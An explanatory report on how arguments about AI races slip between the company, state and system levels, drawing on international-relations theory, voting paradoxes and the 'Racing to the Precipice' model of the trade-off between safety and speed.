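# Slippage between levels of analysis in arguments about AI races and catastrophe

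## What are levels of analysis, and how does an argument slip between them?

A level of analysis is the scale at which someone explains an event. One historian may trace the First World War to the character of Kaiser Wilhelm II, while another traces it to the lack of any authority above the European states. These explanations need not contradict each other, because the first is at the level of a person and the second is at the level of the international system. Developments in artificial intelligence can also be explained at several levels: individual people, the companies that train the most capable AI models (often called labs), states, and the international system.

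Much of the debate is about an AI race, in which each actor speeds up AI development because it fears or expects that others will get there first. The actor can be a company or a country, and writers often begin by discussing one and end by discussing the other. In July 2026, the news outlet Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that "any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat."

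A lab and a country differ in what they can control, who their rivals are, and what they lose by slowing down. A company can delay its own models but can't make its competitors do the same. A government can pass a law that binds every company on its territory, and it can negotiate with other governments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that describes the existing race as one "between predominantly US-headquartered companies", whereas the rival that American policymakers worry about is China. If one American company slows down and another takes its customers, the first may be ruined while the United States loses nothing.

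In this report, slippage means moving from a premise about one level to a conclusion about another without stating a linking premise, which is a claim about how facts at one level produce facts at the other. An argument can legitimately change levels if it has a true linking premise.

A phrase that joins two levels can be harmless. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, defines one risk as "AI developers or state-like actors competing" in a race. That is fine for a catalog, which only has to collect cases. The slip occurs when someone uses evidence about the developers to draw a conclusion about the states. A few words naming the actor can prevent this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the thesis that some actor should race to build artificial general intelligence, and specifies the actor in parentheses as "most often: the US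 government".

### Waltz's three images and Singer's problem

Scholars of international relations ran into the same difficulty. In the spring of 1951, Kenneth Waltz, then a graduate student at Columbia University, was studying for an oral examination and could not make sense of the reading. He later told Halliday and Rosenberg in *Interview with Ken Waltz* (1998) that the writers were "talking past each other" because some located the major causes of events in individuals, some in states and some in the international system. He organized his book on the causes of war, *Man, the State and War* (1959), around these three levels.

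Waltz called the levels "images". In the first image, wars come from human nature or particular leaders, through aggression, selfishness or stupidity. In the second, they come from the internal make-up of states. Lenin's theory that capitalist economies must keep opening new markets by force belongs here, and so does the belief that dictatorships start wars and democracies do not. The third image starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no government above the states makes and enforces rules. Any state may use force, so every state has to prepare for it. On this view, a world made up entirely of decent states would still be dangerous. Waltz wrote in a 2001 preface that expecting reliable peace under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection" of all states.

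Waltz thought the third image the most important, though he needed the other two to explain what particular states do. How much the third image can explain alone is disputed. An essay on the website E-International Relations takes up his line that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them" and examines whether anarchy causes wars or only permits them. The difference matters for arguments about AI because, if anarchy only permits a race, it doesn't determine whether a given government will join, let alone whether it should. Waltz himself resisted moving from a theory of the system to advice, and told Halliday and Rosenberg that "there's no way to read directly from a theory to policy conclusions". His example was the Vietnam War, which he and Hans Morgenthau both opposed, although people took them for hawks because they were realists, theorists who explain world politics by power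 and anarchy.

The other founding text is *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961), in which the political scientist J. David Singer complained that his colleagues had "roamed up and down the ladder of organizational complexity with remarkable abandon". He called this habit "vertical drift". He compared levels to map projections, which are each good enough for certain purposes even though a Mercator map distorts the poles and a polar map distorts the equator.

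He argued that someone who studies the international system sees the whole pattern of alliances and conflicts, but tends to exaggerate the system's power over its members and has to assume that all states behave much alike. Someone who studies single states can see how governments form their goals, and can therefore identify causes as well as correlations. But they are prone to exaggerate the differences between states, especially by seeing virtues in their own state and vices in its current adversary. In writing on AI races, the first distortion appears in claims that competition leaves nobody any choice, and the second in claims that only the other side is racing.

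Singer's most useful point comes near the end. Consider two statements about the same facts:

- When the two most powerful states are in conflict, the international system tends to split into two camps.
- When a powerful state is in conflict with an equal, it tends to press its weaker neighbors to join its side.

These two claims are different. The first is about a system and the second about a state, a researcher would check them by different means, and one could be true without the other (the neighbors might resist the pressure, or might choose sides without being pressured). Singer argued that such claims cannot simply be added together: "A prior translation from one level to another must take place." A linking premise states that translation explicitly. Singer objected to changing levels in the middle of a study, but not to using different levels in separate studies, and he thought a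 single model might someday include both. *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline*, a textbook chapter from LibreTexts, adds that keeping the level fixed makes it harder to cherry-pick evidence from whichever level supplies it.

### The AI company as a fourth level

Neither scholar gave the business firm a level of its own. In a 1960 review of Waltz's book, Singer defended leaving out pressure groups, social classes and parties because they affect world politics mainly through the state. That was a reasonable view of a steel company lobbying for a tariff, but it fits AI companies badly, because they build the models themselves and decide when to train and release them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produces over 90 percent of notable AI models, and a small number of organizations increasingly account for the systems at the frontier. Without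 a level for these firms, an analyst has to describe a company's decision as its chief executive's choice or as United States policy, and either description may be false.

Companies also do not fit neatly inside states. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described the providers of general-purpose AI as "behemoth transnational entities".

This report uses four levels, but other schemes are possible. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, observed that schemes of levels had multiplied since Singer wrote, so scholars now had to choose a scheme before they could choose a level. The four used here are the ones at which people most often make claims about AI races. Another level can be added if an argument depends on something smaller, such as a government ministry or a safety team within a company.

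When companies are treated as a separate level, an argument that moves from companies to states must explain how the two are connected, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) does. The paper proposes ways for the United States to reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It acknowledges the objection that these proposals concern the government, while companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such AI. It responds with three links, real or perceived, between the two. The government may buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, as it had begun to do with military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may also become more entangled with the companies later. And foreign governments may believe in close links that do not exist. Chinese military researchers, for example,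 treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

These links support different conclusions. Procurement and closer ties bear on what the US government will be able to do. Foreign belief bears only on how other governments will react, and it affects their reaction even if it is wrong. Writing out the links lets a reader who rejects one see which part of the argument fails without it.

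The level of analysis is sometimes confused with the unit of analysis. Yurdusev's *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007, first published in 1993) distinguishes the unit, which is the thing being studied, from the level, which concerns how to study it. If the unit is OpenAI, an analyst can explain its behavior by its chief executive's beliefs, its finances, American law, or rivalry between the United States and China. These explanations are at different levels, but they all have the same unit. Checking that an argument stays about the same company is therefore a good start, but it will not catch a writer who explains that company's haste by its chief executive's ambition in one paragraph and by great-power rivalry in the next.

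### Composition, division and the ecological fallacy

Logicians have older names for some of these errors. The fallacy of composition is the inference that what is true of each member is true of the whole. Any one spectator at a football match can see better by standing, but it does not follow that the crowd will see better if everyone stands. The fallacy of division is the reverse inference, from the whole to each member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two together, as mistakes about the properties of parts and composites.

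Both errors appear in arguments about AI races. "No company can risk stopping, so the companies cannot stop" is composition. Each company fears losing ground to the others, but that particular loss would disappear if all of them stopped together. "The race is bad for the world, so it is bad for every company in it" is division. This inference fails because a company might do very well out of a race that leaves the world worse off.

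Whether an inference from part to whole is sound depends on the property in question. If every part of a machine is steel, the machine is steel, but a machine whose parts are all light may still be heavy. We can check such an inference by writing down the assumption behind it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst make this part of their account in *The fallacies of composition and division*. In their theory of argument, both fallacies break the rule that an argument must be valid or become valid once someone makes its unexpressed premises explicit.

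The ecological fallacy is a related error in statistics, in which someone infers something about individuals from a pattern that holds only among groups. ("Ecological" here refers to geographic areas.) The standard demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with about 3.1 percent of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive but weak, at 0.118 on a scale from −1 to +1.

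Robinson then compared the percentage of residents who were foreign-born in each of the 48 states with the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across the Census Bureau's nine large regions, the correlation was −0.619. Someone who had only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely than natives to be literate, when in fact they were less likely. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to live in states where illiteracy was low.

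A correlation between groups can have the same sign as the correlation between individuals but a very different size. In a country that gave Black citizens much worse schooling, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine regions.

Robinson gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation:

*r*ₑ = *k*₁*r* − *k*₂*r*𝓌

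Here *r*ₑ is the correlation among areas, *r* is the correlation among all individuals, and *r*𝓌 is the average correlation among individuals within each area. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on how strongly the two traits cluster by area. This equation is about as strict as a linking premise can get. It shows that a researcher who knows only the figures for states must also find out how the traits correlate within states and how strongly they cluster by state before saying anything about individuals. The sociologists whom Robinson criticized wanted to learn about individuals but used data on areas because they had nothing better. In each case, he wrote, they made the substitution "tacitly rather than explicitly".

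Anyone who compares countries on AI can make the same mistake. If countries with larger AI industries turned out to have stricter safety laws, that would not show whether larger companies within a country are more careful than smaller ones.

### Three games that fit any level

Much of the writing on AI races borrows its reasoning from three simple models. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic treatment of how they apply to states.

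In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each is tempted to exploit the other and afraid of being exploited. A rational player defects in a single round, but cooperation becomes possible if the game repeats indefinitely.

In a stag hunt, each player does best to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if they will not. In Rousseau's example, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether they will.

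A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the navy also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to the United States and China as they pursue superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

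The first two models have players, and almost anything can be a player. Jervis applied them to hunters, to great powers, and to white residents of Rhodesia, each of whom would stay if most others did but wanted to be among the first to leave if there was going to be an exodus. This flexibility makes the models useful but also makes slippage easy. A writer can establish that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, replace "company" with "country", and keep the conclusion.

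Jervis was more cautious about carrying the conclusions over. He thought states could often afford more trust than people in a state of nature, because people are easy to kill, whereas, as Adam Smith put it, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. The same reasoning suggests that a company that depends on its investors' continued support has more to fear from slowing alone than a large country does. A serious objection is that no country might be able to recover from losing a race to superintelligence. Jervis recorded the same dispute over the hydrogen bomb, where opponents of a crash program thought America had a margin of safety and supporters foresaw near-certain catastrophe if the Russians built the bomb first. The dispute is about how vulnerable a country is, so facts about companies will not settle it.

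Some scholars doubt that the models fit even states. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people attribute to it. At the least, calling something a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about particular players and what they want, so it needs evidence about those players.

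### A test for slippage

To test an argument for slippage, a reader writes down who acts in each premise, what they can do, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. The actor may be a group if there is reason to treat it as a single actor. Wherever the actor changes between one premise and the next, or between the premises and the conclusion, the reader looks for a linking premise. If there is none, the reader tries to supply one and asks whether it is true.

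Listing what the actors can do is harder than it sounds. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and it favored building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Applied to the sentence from Axios, the test splits it into two claims.

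| | A company slows alone | A country slows alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The managers and directors of one firm | A government, through rules that bind its firms |
| What they can do | Delay their own models; ask for regulation | Restrain every firm on their territory; bargain with other governments |
| What they know | Their own models well, their competitors' models poorly | What domestic firms disclose, and what intelligence agencies learn about foreign ones |
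| What they may lose | Customers, staff, investors, perhaps the firm | Economic and military standing |
| What they may gain | A little safety, if competitors carry on | More safety, since several firms slow at once |

Some evidence supports the row on knowledge. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

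In the original sentence, only the word "or" connects the two columns. To get from the company to the country, one could add that when a company slows down, no other company in the same country takes its place. That might be true of a country with a single firm at the frontier, but not of the United States, which has several. To get from the country to the company, one could add that a government's rules bind its companies, which is true wherever the government enforces them. But under such rules the companies slow down together, so none loses ground to domestic rivals, though each is still exposed to foreign ones. For American companies, losing ground to domestic rivals was a large part of the danger in slowing alone.

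The two claims may describe different games. A company whose competitors have all slowed down can usually make money by speeding up, which fits the prisoner's dilemma that Axios invoked. A government that expected superintelligence to escape the control of whoever built it would not want to win such a race, and would prefer that everyone slow down. For that government, the situation is closer to a stag hunt. We would need evidence about governments to know whether any of them sees things that way, since it can't be inferred from AI companies' balance sheets.

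## When may a state or a company be treated as a single actor?

Journalists write that Washington fears a Chinese lead, that Beijing wants to catch up, or that Google has decided to release a model. Each phrase relies on the unitary-actor assumption, which is that a state or company can be treated as one person with one set of aims and beliefs. Anyone who tests an argument for slippage has to write down who acts. "The United States" is a common answer, so it matters when that answer is good enough.

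Disagreement among people inside a government doesn't rule out treating the state as a single actor, because a theory can leave out a great deal and still be useful. An economist can predict that a higher tax on cigarettes will reduce smoking without knowing anything about any particular smoker.

### Waltz's comparison with markets

The best-known defense of the assumption is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which developed his third image into a full theory. Waltz assumed that states are unitary actors and want only to survive.

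Waltz took his reasoning from economics. Economists assume that firms maximize profits, although many managers would rather expand their firms or work less. In a competitive market this hardly matters. A firm that neglects its costs loses money and eventually closes, and when a firm finds a cheaper method, others soon copy it. After some years, the remaining firms behave much as if they had all been maximizing profits. Waltz argued that competition has a similar effect on states. A state that neglects its security suffers for it, and states copy rivals whose methods work. Democracies, monarchies and dictatorships that face the same dangers should therefore come to behave alike, for example by arming or finding allies when another state grows too powerful.

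This is a linking premise, since it explains how competition in the international system leads states to behave similarly. It also doesn't require any state to be united. A government whose ministries are always feuding can still build the kind of navy its neighbors have, because some minister can always cite the neighbors' navies as a reason to build one.

In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) replied to Colin Elman, a political scientist who had asked whether theories like Waltz's could also explain the foreign policies of particular states. Waltz answered that his theory explains why states in similar positions act similarly despite their internal differences. Explaining why they act differently, he wrote, requires a theory of foreign policy, because the causes are internal. He added that a theory of international politics can explain what states do only when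 outside pressures dominate their internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

The theory therefore gives reason to expect that, if AI becomes militarily important, several powerful states will try to acquire it and some weaker ones will look for protection. Predicting that the United States will reject a particular treaty next year requires more than the theory. Waltz wrote that to make predictions, people need "all sorts of information, along with a lot of good judgment".

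Waltz thought that states were more like firms in an oligopoly than like sellers in a perfectly competitive market. In a perfectly competitive market, such as one with thousands of wheat farmers, each seller has to accept the going price, and knowing about the individual farm adds nothing. An oligopoly has only a few large sellers, who can influence prices and maneuver around each other. Waltz noted that Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson had both shown in 1933 that the behavior of firms in an oligopoly is indeterminate, which is why economists needed theories of the firm. An AI race among a handful of companies, or between two large countries, also has few competitors. Someone who cites Waltz to show that competition leaves a government no choice is therefore relying on an analogy that implies the government does have choices.

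Selection is also slower among states than among firms. Firms close every day, but great powers seldom disappear, so a badly run one can last for generations. Competition may therefore take much longer to eliminate the states that don't behave as Waltz's theory predicts than the few years many people expect an AI race to last.

### Allison's three explanations of one decision

Waltz left the inside of the state out of his theory. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the Cuban missile crisis to try to show how much this omission can hide. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers deliberated in secret for about a week, under the threat of nuclear war, and chose a naval blockade. Allison chose a case that looked favorable to the unitary-actor assumption, because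 a government should be most likely to act like a single calculating person in those conditions.

Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the episode with three different models:

- **Model I, rational policy.** The government has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would lead to, and it picks the best. To explain an action, the analyst looks for a goal that would make the action a sensible choice.
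- **Model II, organizational process.** The government is a loose alliance of large organizations that act according to routines. Leaders can choose only among the things that these organizations are prepared to do.
- **Model III, bureaucratic politics.** Officials with different jobs, information and ambitions bargain with one another. The result may be something that none of them wanted.

Graham Allison compared his three models of government action to three guesses about who is moving the pieces in a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one person is making them according to a plan. But several organizations might each be moving their own set of pieces by a fixed routine, or several players might share control of the pieces and argue over every move.

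Each model gives a different answer to the question of why Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike on the missile sites.

A Model I analyst explains the blockade as the best of the available options. Doing nothing would have made American promises worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missiles. An invasion would have sent American troops against about 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some of the missiles. A blockade used America's naval strength close to home, left room for stronger measures if it failed, and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

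A Model II analyst looks at where the options came from. Most of the advisers, and Kennedy himself, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. The planners' version covered airports and storage depots as well as the missile sites. They said the strike had to be extensive because American manuals classified this type of missile as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, someone checked more carefully and found that moving the missiles took six days. A small strike then became an option again, but the blockade was already in place. The blockade was chosen partly because the classification in the manuals had led planners to rule out a small strike.

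A Model III analyst looks at which people took part in the decision. The secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, first argued that the missiles made little military difference, then settled on the blockade when he saw that President Kennedy wanted a strong response. The president's brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. On the Wednesday, while the president was campaigning in Connecticut, these two and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen formed a coalition for the blockade. They were the advisers the president trusted most, and the supporters of an air strike, who included the military chiefs, gave him reason to hesitate. Allison thought that the air strike might have gone ahead if any one of several such accidents had been missing. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been president, "the world might have been blown up".

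These accounts lead to different expectations about the next crisis. If Model I is right, another president in the same strategic position would probably make the same choice, whereas under Model III, different advisers might have started a war. The models also differ on deterrence. Model I implies that a government will not start a war it expects to lose. Allison's counterexample was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan went ahead even though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, predicted that he would "run wild" for six months to a year but had no confidence of winning if the war went on for two or three.

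Allison's historical account is less reliable than his models. Most accounts say that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time, and that the Navy obeyed. Allison calculated from the time and place of the first boarding that the ships had stayed on their original line, but he conceded that his reconstruction was partly speculative. Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the edition neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

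Even if Allison was right about everything, he did not refute Waltz. Allison's models explain the decisions of governments, and he explicitly set aside explanations based on the international system. Waltz might predict that a superpower will react strongly to missiles near its coast. Allison's models would explain whether it reacts with a blockade or an air strike, which mattered more in 1962.

### Putnam's two-level games

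When two governments negotiate, each national leader also bargains at home with legislators, officials and interest groups. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) calls this a two-level game. A move that makes sense in one negotiation may be a disaster in the other. Robert Strauss, who negotiated trade agreements for the United States in the 1970s, said he had spent as much time negotiating with Congress and with American industry and labor as with foreign countries.

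Putnam's main case was an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, so the agreement was not simply a trade of concessions among three countries. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but privately favored the stimulus, and the summit helped him get it past his opponents at home. Germany therefore had at least two positions on the stimulus. Putnam recommended treating "the state" as plural and calling it "they".

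Putnam's central concept is the win-set, the set of international agreements that would win enough support at home if people had to accept or reject them as they stood. Negotiators can only make a deal that is in both countries' win-sets. He used a diagram to show that a smaller win-set can either help a country or cause the negotiation to fail.

Suppose two countries have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs but disagree about how many times a year inspectors may visit data centers. Country X wants many inspections, and its legislature will reject any treaty with fewer than four. Country Y wants few, and the most it can accept depends on how many of its legislators have to agree.

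| Votes needed in country Y | Most inspections Y can accept | Deals that both countries can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Unanimity | 3 | None |

If Y needs only a simple majority, X can push for as many as ten inspections. If Y needs two-thirds, its negotiator can truthfully say that seven would not pass, and Y gets a better deal. If Y needs unanimity, there is no treaty, even though most legislators in both countries would have accepted anything from four to ten inspections. An observer who treated X and Y as single actors might conclude that neither country was willing to compromise.

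American negotiators used this kind of leverage over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, when they warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A dictatorship can't use the argument as easily, because foreigners assume the dictator can do as he likes. But domestic approval matters outside democracies too. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

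Putnam also distinguished two reasons for breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it through at home. During trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused. Inspections and the prospect of future dealings can reduce the temptation to cheat, but they don't help a president who lacks the votes in the Senate. Congress addressed this second problem in 1974 with a law that guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote. Modelling two countries as two players in a prisoner's dilemma leaves out involuntary defection.

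Division at home can even make a deal easier to reach. Suppose 45 percent of a legislature would accept only treaty A, another 45 percent would accept only treaty B, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each treaty could get 55 percent of the vote, so the government could offer either one. In a more united legislature, where 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, the government could offer only A.

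Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge the two-level games framework, which Putnam himself described as a metaphor that still needed a formal theory. The framework also requires a lot of information, and Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. Foreign governments may therefore treat even a badly divided state as a single actor because they can't see its divisions.

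### Wendt on where a state's aims come from

The unitary-actor assumption gives the actor a set of aims as well as unity, and people who use it usually treat those aims as fixed before the competition starts. Wendt (1987) examined this part of the assumption in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory*. In Waltz's theory, states already exist and have their own aims, and the international system limits what they can do. World-system theory starts instead from a single worldwide capitalist economy, which produces the states. Wendt argued that each theory takes for granted what the other tries to explain.

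His alternative came from a school of sociology called structuration theory, in which agents and structures help to make each other and neither comes first. For example, nobody can be a landlord without property law, but that law survives only because people keep signing leases, paying rent and taking one another to court. In another article, Wendt applied the same idea to what states want, arguing that their interests develop as they interact and learn through institutions.

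People often argue that China is determined to dominate AI, so the United States must race. This assumes that American behavior can't change China's aim. But if American officials announce a race, they may strengthen the people in Beijing who want one, and the same can happen in the other direction. Putnam's account of the Bonn summit includes a small example of foreign pressure shifting the balance between factions in Germany and Japan, though there it helped the side that wanted to cooperate.

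Wendt's argument doesn't establish how fast aims change, which a forecaster would need to know. It may be reasonable to treat a government's aims as fixed over a few months, but doing so over twenty years of rivalry is much riskier, because by then the rivalry will have shaped the ministries, companies and careers that depend on it.

### Can a group really be an agent?

Some philosophers think the single-actor assumption, treated so far as a convenient fiction, is occasionally literally true. They think certain groups have judgments of their own that differ from those of their members.

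The argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if, and only if, the contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant did it. List describes the pattern of opinions that causes trouble:

| | Did the contract prohibit it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
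|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. But if the court decides each question by majority, it will hold that the contract prohibited the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. Together, these holdings contradict the law that all three judges accept. Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma and pointed out that it can affect any group that must form judgments on connected questions.

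A company's board could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its policy is to delay a new model if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and three directors split the same way as the judges. If they vote directly on whether to delay the model, they release it on schedule, by two votes to one. If they vote separately on the danger and the safeguards, then apply the policy to the results, they delay it. The company's judgment is then that it should wait, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

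Other voting rules do not get rid of the problem. The impossibility theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) shows that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it must work for any combination of consistent opinions, give every member the same weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up, for example by letting its answers to some questions dictate its answers to others, as the directors did when they applied the policy, or by giving one member the final say.

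List and Pettit conclude that a well-organized group can be an agent in its own right. To act sensibly over time, it has to keep its judgments consistent, which sometimes means overruling most of its members on a particular question. So "the board believes the model is unsafe" and "most directors believe the model is unsafe" are different claims, because one can be true while the other is false.

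One skeptical reply is that if a group's attitudes must come from its members' attitudes by a fixed rule, such as majority voting, then the theorem seems to show that groups are not rational agents. The disagreement is partly about whether a group may depart from such a rule when it produces a contradiction. Boards often do this by reconsidering a vote when someone notices that it conflicts with an earlier one.

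Both sides can agree that organization matters. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on judgment aggregation, contrasts organized groups with a crowd of pedestrians, which can't be an agent because it has no way of forming a joint judgment. By this standard, a company with a board and a government with a decision procedure both qualify as agents. The AI industry does not, because it has no way of turning its members' views into a joint decision. When someone says the industry has decided to race, there may be many separate decisions to explain rather than one.

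A company can be an agent and still not satisfy the unitary-actor assumption. The same three directors, with the same opinions, would release the model or delay it depending on the voting procedure they used. To predict what such a company will do, we have to know its procedures.

### When the assumption is safe

Treating a state or company as one actor is safer when selection is strong, control is centralized, internal interests are aligned, or the question is about general patterns. An argument rarely needs all four conditions. Strong selection supports claims about what most surviving competitors will be like, even if none of them is internally united. Central control and aligned interests support claims about what a particular government or company will decide.

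**Strong selection** means that actors who behave differently soon fail or have to change. The US government faces little such pressure. Voters replace presidents, but no rival is likely to eliminate the country for choosing the wrong AI policy, unless the race is itself that dangerous. The Chinese party-state is also secure against other states, and its leaders may worry more about losing power at home. AI companies come closest to facing strong selection, because they need investors and customers and can go bankrupt. But a rich parent company can support an AI division for years, and the leading companies are few enough that they still have real choices despite competition.

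**Central control** means that someone can make a decision and have the rest of the organization carry it out. In the United States, this depends on the decision. A president can order a covert operation or tighten many export controls without a vote in Congress, but needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty and needs Congress to approve spending. The Chinese Communist Party has much greater formal control than a US president because it appoints the senior people in the ministries, the army and the provinces, and no independent legislature or court can overrule it. Local officials can still delay carrying out orders or send misleading reports upward. Most AI development happens in companies, so how far either government directs it is a separate question.

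Companies usually have clear lines of command, and a chief executive can set a release date. But that control can fail at critical moments. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the board was gone. During those few days, the board and most of the staff wanted different things, so a claim about what OpenAI wanted had no clear meaning.

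**Aligned internal interests** make central control less necessary, because people who want the same thing tend to act together without orders. In Washington, some officials promote exports while others try to keep technology away from China. In Beijing, officials responsible for economic growth and those responsible for political control can disagree about how freely AI companies should operate. Within an AI company, shares give most employees a common interest in the company's value, which probably makes them more united about raising money than about whether to delay a profitable model for safety.

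**Questions about patterns** concern what competitors of a certain kind tend to do over time, such as whether large countries will build up their own supplies of advanced chips if they fear being cut off, or whether AI companies will copy a rival's successful product. The unitary-actor assumption is a reasonable place to start with both, for the reasons Waltz gave. It is a poor guide to whether the Senate will ratify a particular treaty, Chinese leaders will accept inspectors at a particular site, or a particular company will hold back its next model when its own safety team objects. Those outcomes depend on who has to agree and what happens if they don't.

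## Who are the players in formal models of an AI race?

Game theory treats each player as a single actor, so anyone who builds a formal model of an AI race makes the unitary-actor assumption and has to choose which actors it applies to. Some researchers model companies and others model states. One of the earliest models has "teams", which could be either.

To predict what the players will do, researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as mutual defection is in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt has both a good equilibrium and a bad one.

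### The teams in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
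4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

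The number *µ* measures how much skill matters. If *µ* is large, the teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If *µ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

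*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Extra teams add danger because each team becomes less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

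| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

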